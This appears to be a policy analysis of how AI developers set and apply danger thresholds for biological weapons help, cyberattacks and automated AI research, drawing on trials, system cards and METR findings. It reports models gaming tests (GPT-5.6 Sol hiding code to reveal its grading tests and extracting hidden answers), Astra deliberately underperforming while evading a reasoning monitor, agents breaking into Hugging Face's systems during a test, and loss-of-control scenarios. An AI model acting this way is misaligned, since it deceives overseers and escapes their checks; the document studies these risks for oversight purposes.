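The model stayed below the threshold mainly because it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and because it had poor strategic judgement, even carrying out plans in which it had itself found flaws. Anthropic also took into account that AI tends to do worse in real work than in tests. The company could not check in a laboratory whether any of the model's biological designs would work.

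Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 could help experts a great deal but could not replace the rarest experts. That distinction decided the result, and Anthropic had added it to the threshold only two weeks earlier, on 26 May. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of companies' terms, describes the earlier wording as focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic called the change a clarification and said in its policy that the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about.

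There is a fair case for the new wording, because almost any good research tool helps experts, and a threshold based on help alone would catch many models that add little danger. But Mythos 5 looks much closer to the old threshold than to the new one, and may well have crossed the old one. A foreign government that received only the verdict "CB-2 not crossed" would not know this.

In September 2026, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the next version, Mythos 5.1, had also reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released the public version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. In a review of that decision on the forum LessWrong, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, enlarge its trials with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. Larger trials would probably help most, since the June decision relied heavily on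 exercises with five or six teams.

### Acting when help cannot be ruled out

Anthropic takes precautions before it has proof that a model has reached CB-1. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could not rule out a dangerous degree of help with weapons, according to the model's *System card* (2025). These safeguards include security measures against theft of the model and filters that block answers about weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic still said it was hard to be fully confident that a model had passed CB-1, and that it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. OpenAI has taken a similar precautionary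 approach to cyberattacks.

The rule implies something about risk tolerance, which an invented example can show. Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million a year, mostly in legitimate research that the filters block by mistake. If the model really does give dangerous help, they prevent an expected $10 billion of harm a year. The safeguards are then worth having whenever the chance of dangerous help is above 1%:

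$100 million ÷ $10 billion = 1%

A company that waited until it was 95% sure would be treating the harm as barely greater than the burden of preventing it. For CB-1, the harm seems vast and the burden of safeguards seems fairly small, so it makes sense to act on even a small chance.

But "cannot be ruled out" doesn't specify how low the chance must be. Nobody can reduce the chance to zero, so a company that says it has ruled out a danger means that the chance is below some figure it hasn't stated. One company may use 10% and another 0.1%, and both can claim to follow the same rule. Two governments that adopted the rule could disagree in the same way without noticing.

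Anthropic used a different standard for CB-2, relying on its best overall judgement rather than requiring itself to rule out CB-2 before treating the model as below the threshold. Mythos 5 would probably have failed the stricter test, because Anthropic placed it near the border and thought it might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Anthropic probably chose the looser standard because full protection at CB-2 costs far more, since it has to withstand well-funded attackers as well as amateurs. By the arithmetic above, a higher cost justifies waiting for a higher probability, but the harm from a new weapon could also be much greater, which justifies acting at a lower one. Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would show which effect is larger.

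### A trial with 153 beginners

The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners with this kind of work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Using a harmless virus, the participants had to complete five tasks that together model creating a virus from its known genetic sequence. The only instruction they received was safety training and the goal of each task.

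The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, and assessors marked the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, helped fund the study but had no authority over its design.

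That measure was completion of all three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without AI (6.6%) completed them, which is no meaningful difference. The AI group did better at growing cells, the most routine of the three tasks, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, although chance could explain the gap. The AI group also got further on average. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them.

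The success rates of 5.2% and 6.6% do not rule out that the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial with the internet group's success rate would need roughly 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate.

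After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling, including no effect. They put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. This is decent evidence against an enormous effect on beginners in the summer of 2025 and weak evidence for a modest benefit.

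Whether a modest effect is dangerous depends on how much risk a government will tolerate. For the three central tasks, the researchers estimate that the model multiplied the success rate by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, so the interval corresponds to rates from about 4.5% to 15.5% with the model. Among 100 equally determined beginners, the estimate implies about two extra successes, and the interval runs from two fewer to nine more. A government that would accept two extra successes but not nine can't decide from this trial.

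It also can't turn these percentages into a forecast of attacks. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and never had to buy materials, set up equipment or combine the tasks into one project, so real attackers would probably succeed less often. The number of people who would try is also unknown, though it is not zero. WDBO reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had found unnamed people attempting to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

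The trial is directly relevant to CB-1 because its participants closely resemble the people in that definition. Four-fifths were undergraduates, and about the same share came from scientific or technical fields. One of the models they could use was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had already put under ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help. After eight weeks of laboratory work, Hong and colleagues could not rule this out either, so the trial doesn't show that Anthropic overreacted.

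### Why the trial doesn't settle the question for later models

Mythos 5 came out more than nine months after the trial ended. Some of the problems that held the participants back look like ones that better models would fix. In the DNA assembly task, for example, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools for biologists make fewer such errors. Users may also improve. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image.

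Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to learn from a video than from text. People who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. So a model that scores higher on virology questions may be little extra help to someone who keeps contaminating their samples. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst the most advanced models could do.

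The trial provides even less evidence about CB-2. Beginners often can't tell when a model is wrong, but experts can correct it and ask better questions. Anthropic's concern about Mythos 5 was about well-funded teams of experts, and a model that helps beginners only a little could still help experts a lot. Anthropic's own trials of Mythos 5 are more recent and did include experts, but they stopped at written plans, so they can't show whether the help would carry over to laboratory work. It would be worth repeating the 2025 trial with current models and a few hundred participants, even though this would be slow and expensive and the models would probably be out of date by the time the results appeared. A repeat would show whether the effect on beginners is growing, which no question set can show.

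### What happens after a model crosses a threshold

Anthropic first published its policy in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company committed at the time to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic pairs ability levels with safeguards and calls these pairings "if-then" commitments.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that unconditional promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone. It describes this as a collective action problem, because the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace",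 and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

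These promises cover only models that cross a separate threshold for automating AI research, not those that cross only CB-1 or CB-2. For CB-2, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, along with policy recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It had already partly done this with Fable 5 by adding filters that restrict advanced biological research, although it had judged the model to be below the threshold.

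The larger gap is in security. For models at CB-2, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm with a stolen copy. Yet it thought a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities. If Anthropic had declared that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, it would have had great difficulty meeting its own recommendation, but it would not have been obliged to stop.

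The main objection to the new policy is that every company can reason in the same way. Koessler and colleagues had the same worry about baselines that include rivals' expected models. In a close race, no company has clear evidence of a lead, so the promise to delay lapses when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a lead. The collective action argument is weakest for a company's most capable model, because if no rival's model offers an attacker the same help, holding that model back reduces the danger, at least until a rival catches up.

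Anthropic can answer that a promise it would break under pressure is worth little, and that it is more honest to say so in advance. It can still pause whenever it chooses, and says it would strongly consider doing so even where the appendix doesn't require it. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. These are real merits, but they do much more to inform outsiders than to give them commitments they can rely on. Under the old policy, a foreign government could at least use Anthropic's promises to predict what it would do if its safeguards fell short. Now the government would also have to know how Anthropic sees its competitors.

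Because a pause is no longer guaranteed, more depends on the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one of the periodic assessments that the new policy requires. For eleven months after Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 filters in May 2025, they did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the added danger was probably limited. But the filters were missing even though Anthropic had correctly applied its rule about when a model needs them.

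Outside reviewers might catch such failures sooner. The policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request one. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) says the Trust had not done so for the August report and urges it to request one next time.

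## Cyberattacks: how levels and test conditions decide the result

Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below its highest biological threshold but admitted that the case was close. In 2026 OpenAI had to make a similar judgement about cyberattacks and declared that its newest model had crossed the top threshold, although some of the evidence was mixed.

OpenAI applied the rules in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI attaches no probability to those figures, so they aren't a risk threshold.

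### High and Critical

Both levels refer to "hardened" systems, whose owners have added extra protections. The Critical level also refers to zero-day flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI then requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by running whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Strong security for the model; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against the model's own unauthorised actions before large-scale internal use |
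| Critical | Without human help, find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI's High and Critical levels are closer than the difference in their consequences suggests. OpenAI's explanation of High includes models that can develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems. Such a model is Critical only if it can do this without human help, at every level of severity and in many critical systems, and OpenAI hasn't defined "many".

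OpenAI's staff set some test scores in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group weighs these scores along with all the other evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides whether the model has reached the level, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

### From High to Critical in seven months

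In February 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity. It had not applied that level to a cyber capability before. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development. By 18 August, it had "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

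Another reason for caution was that in July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The rule about halting until safeguards exist therefore no longer required a halt when the rating became official. OpenAI had acted on the possibility of a Critical rating weeks earlier, which is better than waiting for certainty, but outsiders couldn't check whether its partial pauses were as strict as the halt in the framework. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected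 to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its strongest cyber functions restricted. A small group of testers could use them first, followed by approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Defenders decide what to repair first partly by writing programs that prove a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such programs with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity.

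### The evidence for Critical

In OpenAI's published tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. However, OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate on this version was 31.5%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI rated High.

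The card also compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High. Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last two tests below.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in large browser components | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Working out how a program functions without its source code (four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software similar to OpenAI's internal tools | 1 of 22 targets | 10 of 22 |
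| Finding and using flaws in real products | 34 of 226 challenges | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra did better on all five tests, but its lead ranges from six percentage points to ten times as many successes. A company could conclude that Astra was a modest improvement or a major advance, depending on whether it relied on the first test or the third.

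The most direct evidence comes from exercises in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that the copy of the browser being tested lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

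Irregular's findings are harder to reconcile with the rating. It observed "no successful attacks on fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI and Irregular may be using "hardened" differently, but outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI withheld the product names, the detailed configurations and how the attacks worked. It had a good reason, since many users may not have installed the fixes yet. It gave less reason for other omissions. The card describes a success against one browser and one operating system but omits how many attempts were made and how many other targets were tried. It gives an indicative threshold for each biological test but none for the cyber tests, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far GPT-6 Sol is from Critical. OpenAI also published only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards.

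Two products do not obviously count as "many hardened real-world critical systems". But as a precaution, the rating is as easy to defend as Anthropic's caution over CB-1, because unnecessary restrictions do much less harm than a missed danger. A foreign government comparing OpenAI's "Critical" with Anthropic's "CB-2 not crossed" would learn as much about how each company handles doubtful cases as about what the models can do.

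### When a rival releases a model without safeguards

OpenAI's requirements can also change while the model stays the same. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own in that field. OpenAI says it must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to show that they are.

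The argument for this clause is the same as for any moving baseline. Once criminals have an equivalent model without safeguards, OpenAI's refusals mainly hinder defenders. The gap between 2.4% and 92% on legitimate defensive work shows that refusals can hinder them a lot.

The clause could let one careless company lower the standard for everyone. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of misuse and a rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 25%, still more than the rival's, as long as it judged that the overall risk had barely changed. If every developer had the same clause, all of them could end up with safeguards only slightly better than those of the least careful one. The rival's model might also be slower, more expensive or harder to obtain than Astra, in which case criminals would gain from weaker safeguards on Astra even though they had an alternative.

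Most of the protection therefore depends on how OpenAI interprets the word "meaningfully". The duty to announce the change is more useful to outsiders because they can see whether OpenAI has met it. OpenAI did strengthen its safeguards with Astra, which refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get round its restrictions on cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a government that relies on OpenAI's thresholds still has to watch rival developers, as it would if it relied on Anthropic's promises to delay.

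### What ten attempts can show

In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 attempted attacks on a 32-step simulated network. A checkpoint of the same model (a version saved later in its development) completed 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the later checkpoint was twice as good as the first or that GPT-5.5 was equal to it. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 26% to 88% for 6 successes in 10 and 7% to 65% for 3 in 10, so most of the first range overlaps with the second. If two models had the same true success rate and nine successes between them, then more than a third of the time their results would differ by at least three successes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, the institute would need about 42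 attempts with each model.

The uncertainty matters most near a threshold. Suppose a government restricts any model that can complete the network in at least half of its attempts. A model with a true success rate of 60% should be restricted, but in a test of ten attempts it has about a one-in-six chance of succeeding fewer than five times. Even ten failures in a row would not prove that a model can't complete the network, because a model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts over the long run has about a 6% chance of that result.

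More attempts would help, but each one takes time and computing power. A small sample can still be useful. Three successes show that Mythos Preview could complete the attack under those conditions, which may be enough for a threshold defined as "can do this at all".

### Harness, budget and refusals

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) explains how test conditions change a score. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness condensed its earlier work, which let the model keep track of a long task. A tester whose harness lacked that feature would have underestimated the model.

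Testers can compare two models fairly by giving both the same harness, but to find out whether a model has reached a dangerous level, they need the best harness that a capable attacker could plausibly build. OpenAI asks outside testers to include at least one run with Codex, its own agent software. This request is somewhat against its interests, because a developer that wants to stay below a threshold benefits from weak tests.

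The token budget limits how much text a model can read and write during an attempt. When the UK institute raised its budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher budget. If this gain is relative, a 59% improvement would take a model from an average of 10 of the 32 steps to about 16. The model would then reach a threshold set at half of the steps only with the larger budget. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get from a model.

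A success rate can also mislead if it is reported without the number of tokens each attempt uses. If an attempt uses 100 million tokens, a 30% success rate means an average of about 330 million tokens per success. Across the interval of 7% to 65%, the average ranges from about 1.4 billion tokens down to about 150 million. A government agency could afford any amount in that range, but an amateur might not be able to afford even the smallest. Testers can miss a danger, but they can also exaggerate it by allowing a far larger budget than the attackers in the risk model would have. Real attackers may also get fewer chances than the simulation allows, because a failed attempt can alert the people defending the network.

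Refusals lower a score without showing that the model lacks the ability. The Astra card has an example from biology, a test of 60 questions with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra answered 38 questions correctly (63.3%). OpenAI then counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, which raised the score to 90%. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, and by that method the result would be 38 of 44, or 86%. Astra is below the threshold on the raw score and above it on both adjusted scores. For both cyber and biological thresholds, the best solution is to test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, as OpenAI's framework calls for.

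A model might also hide what it can do. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instruction also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers it got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This shows that Astra can hide its abilities when instructed, not that it does so without being told to. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this covertly.

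Tests also commonly overestimate what a model can do. Models sometimes find a shortcut that earns the points without doing the task, and METR's estimate for one OpenAI model fell by more than half after reviewers removed such cases.

### One network and all networks

Even a perfectly run test can measure something narrower than the threshold covers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a test's fixed set of tasks from its accuracy on the wider class of tasks they represent.

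Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets, or 45.5%. OpenAI can measure Astra's success rate against those 22 precisely by repeating the test. But if OpenAI wants to know how Astra would do against similar software elsewhere, the 22 targets are only a sample, and the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 68% even if every repeat gives the same result. That interval also assumes that the targets were picked at random. Test designers rarely do this, and may instead choose targets because they are interesting or easy to set up.

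By this standard, the UK network is a sample of one. A thousand attempts would give a very precise success rate for that network, but officials would still know little about how the rate varies across hospitals, banks and town councils. OpenAI's Critical level explicitly concerns a wide class of systems. The best way to improve the evidence for it would be to add hardened targets of different kinds, which would help much more than repeating the test on the same browser.

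Testers can't cover the whole class, and new networks are expensive to build. But testers can state which systems their tasks resemble, so each country can judge how far the published rate applies to its own systems.

### What a report must state

Several bodies have begun to set out what testers should disclose. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published guidance for outside evaluators that covers choosing tests and bringing out a model's full ability. OpenAI had proposed its own list two months earlier. Anyone who wants to compare a score with a threshold would need a report that gives at least:

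- the ability in question, and why the chosen tasks represent it;
- the exact version of the model, its settings and which safeguards were active;
- the harness, tools, token budget and number of attempts, and whether performance was still rising at the largest budget;
- the number of successes and the confidence interval, for these tasks and, where possible, for the wider class;
- how the testers counted refusals, and how they looked for shortcuts, leaked answers and deliberate failure.

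OpenAI's list covers most of these but is meant for evaluations in general. For a threshold, testers should also write down, before they run the model, which score counts as crossing it and what to do when the interval includes that score.

The second of these can decide the outcome. If the threshold on the UK network is 50%, the first version of Mythos Preview is below it on the central estimate of 30% but above it on the upper end of the interval, 65%. Governments can each apply their own rule if the report includes the count and the conditions. If it says only "below threshold", they are left with the rule the testers chose.

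## Automated AI research: a threshold without an agreed unit

The danger from automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, depends on what happens across a whole company. The same model might double the pace of research at one company and add little at another whose experiments are already waiting for computing power. Testers therefore can't measure this danger the way they measure a model's hacking ability, by giving it a network to attack and counting its successes. Developers have set goals and thresholds anyway, but in units that don't convert into one another.

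### From faster research to lost control

The extreme case is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design their own successors with little or no human involvement. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today" and that developers should not pursue it until it is safe (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*).

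The feared loss of control starts when a company gives its models more research tasks because they work faster than people. The models then produce code and results faster than the staff can check them, and later use methods that the staff don't understand. If a model at that stage has a hidden flaw, such as a habit of concealing its mistakes, it could build the same flaw into its successor. The staff would still be formally in charge but would have lost practical control. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's view that AI could then become "more dangerous, less aligned, and, on the whole, a danger to people".

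An automated researcher could also work on safety, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out. If oversight improved as quickly as ability, faster research might do little harm. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. But it also described itself as "highly uncertain" that AI would outrun human control. Nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate the probability of any step.

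People could also misuse the faster research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's concern that it could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation" of other powerful models. The British and American institutes have raised a similar concern about agents that help develop AI specialised for causing harm.

Neither kind of harm would stay in the developer's country. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems over the internet in July, and could have done so just as easily across a border. OpenAI says RSI didn't directly cause that incident, but cites the incident as a preview of the risks. A government can normally protect its public by keeping a dangerous product off the market, but these harms can arise while a company is using a model internally, before releasing it. Other countries then depend on whatever limit the developer or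 its home government has chosen.

### Near one threshold and far from another

By the autumn of 2026, the main published figures were:

| Measure | Reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of Anthropic's progress on benchmarks | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Covers tasks that are easy to check |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times | Ignores bottlenecks elsewhere in the company |
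| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| OpenAI's "research intern" goal | Reached | Allows human help without a stated limit |
| METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | Depends on how testers score cheating |

Only the pace of progress corresponds to a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. The threshold is a sustained doubling of that pace attributable to AI, and Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to models that cross it. In 2025 Anthropic's test was instead whether a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or speed up development too much, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

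METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

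Whether this crosses the threshold depends on what "attributable" means. If the overall pace must double with AI as the main cause, 1.9 is so close to 2 that METR's interval is too wide to tell whether the threshold has been crossed. If AI alone must double the pace, Anthropic is further from the threshold. The pace rose by 90%, and AI's 80% share of that rise is 72 percentage points, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. The overall figure would have to reach 2.25 for AI's part to amount to a doubling, and 2.25 is also within METR's interval.

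In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to METR's findings by promising a company report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

Here too, the result depends on the baseline. METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR measured, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. The choice of models also affects the result. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. A foreign institute that could test only public models would probably have put Anthropic further from its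 threshold.

Anthropic's index of the research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This change is much steeper than the change in the pace of progress, but the index is also further from any obvious limit. If a project takes 100 days, and AI does 26 days of the work almost instantly while people do the rest at their old speed, the project takes 74 days, so the pace rises by only 35%. To double the pace in this way, AI would have to do half of the work.

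Anthropic's measured research pace rose by much more than 35%, probably because Claude also helps with research it doesn't lead. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly through AI assistance, not fully autonomous contributions. A government that set its limit at AI leading half of all research would therefore find Anthropic about halfway to that limit, while one that set it at a doubling of research pace would find Anthropic at or near it.

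The staff's estimate of 12 times would put the company far past either. METR treated it as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into answering an informal poll, and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up a whole company as much.

OpenAI instead describes a kind of worker. In September, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organisation. But over the preceding six months, people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

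OpenAI doesn't specify how often the intern must succeed or how much help it may have. Its next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. OpenAI treats both as goals, and neither definition requires safeguards. If a regulator used the intern as a threshold, OpenAI would already have crossed it, while Anthropic might have an equally capable system without calling it an intern.

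### Three time horizons for one model

METR's time horizon looks more like an ordinary test. METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Cheating caused problems for this method in June 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

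METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding bugs in the test. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or almost six years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate places the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest is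 nearly seven working weeks.

If a government had set a threshold at 40 hours, the model would have been below it by METR's usual rule and above it by the other two. METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, and that may well be right. But it based this conclusion mainly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI ability, and very little on the test meant to measure the ability.

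Cheating also affects the risk itself. A model that fakes results and hides what it has done is a poor choice to run research unsupervised, even if its true horizon is only 11 hours. An honest model with a 71-hour horizon might be safer in that job, but a threshold based only on the horizon would restrict the honest model first.

### OpenAI's proposal for common measures

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, calls for the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for the most advanced models. OpenAI wants the standards to cover how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) and how much autonomous research happens inside a company. They would also identify which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review, and set common rules for classifying and reporting incidents. Governments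 and operators of critical infrastructure would also get secure channels for exchanging warnings.

The work would run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the counterpart of the British institute, along with national industry bodies and the existing network of AI institutes. They would consult independent experts, academics and the developers of open and closed models.

Governments would then decide whether and how to put the standards into their own law. OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models". It compared the arrangement to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. Under this arrangement, countries would recognize a common method, and each would choose its own limit.

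InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's three reasons for countries to act together: national rules on testing and reporting are fragmenting, countries that act alone face a collective action problem, and expertise in advanced AI is unevenly spread. Shared measures would help most with fragmentation. If Anthropic and OpenAI both had to report the share of research their models lead, using the same definition of "lead" and the same outside raters, a government could at least compare the two figures. It could then set its own limit, such as 20% or 60%, without inventing its own method.

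Shared definitions do much less to solve the collective action problem, because a cautious company can still lose ground to rivals that measure progress the same way. A government that leaves the standards out of its law also gives its own companies an advantage. OpenAI has promised elsewhere to advocate for compatible approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. But in its earlier plan for American law, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards but have no power to block the models, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Neither proposal would give an outside body the power to enforce a threshold.

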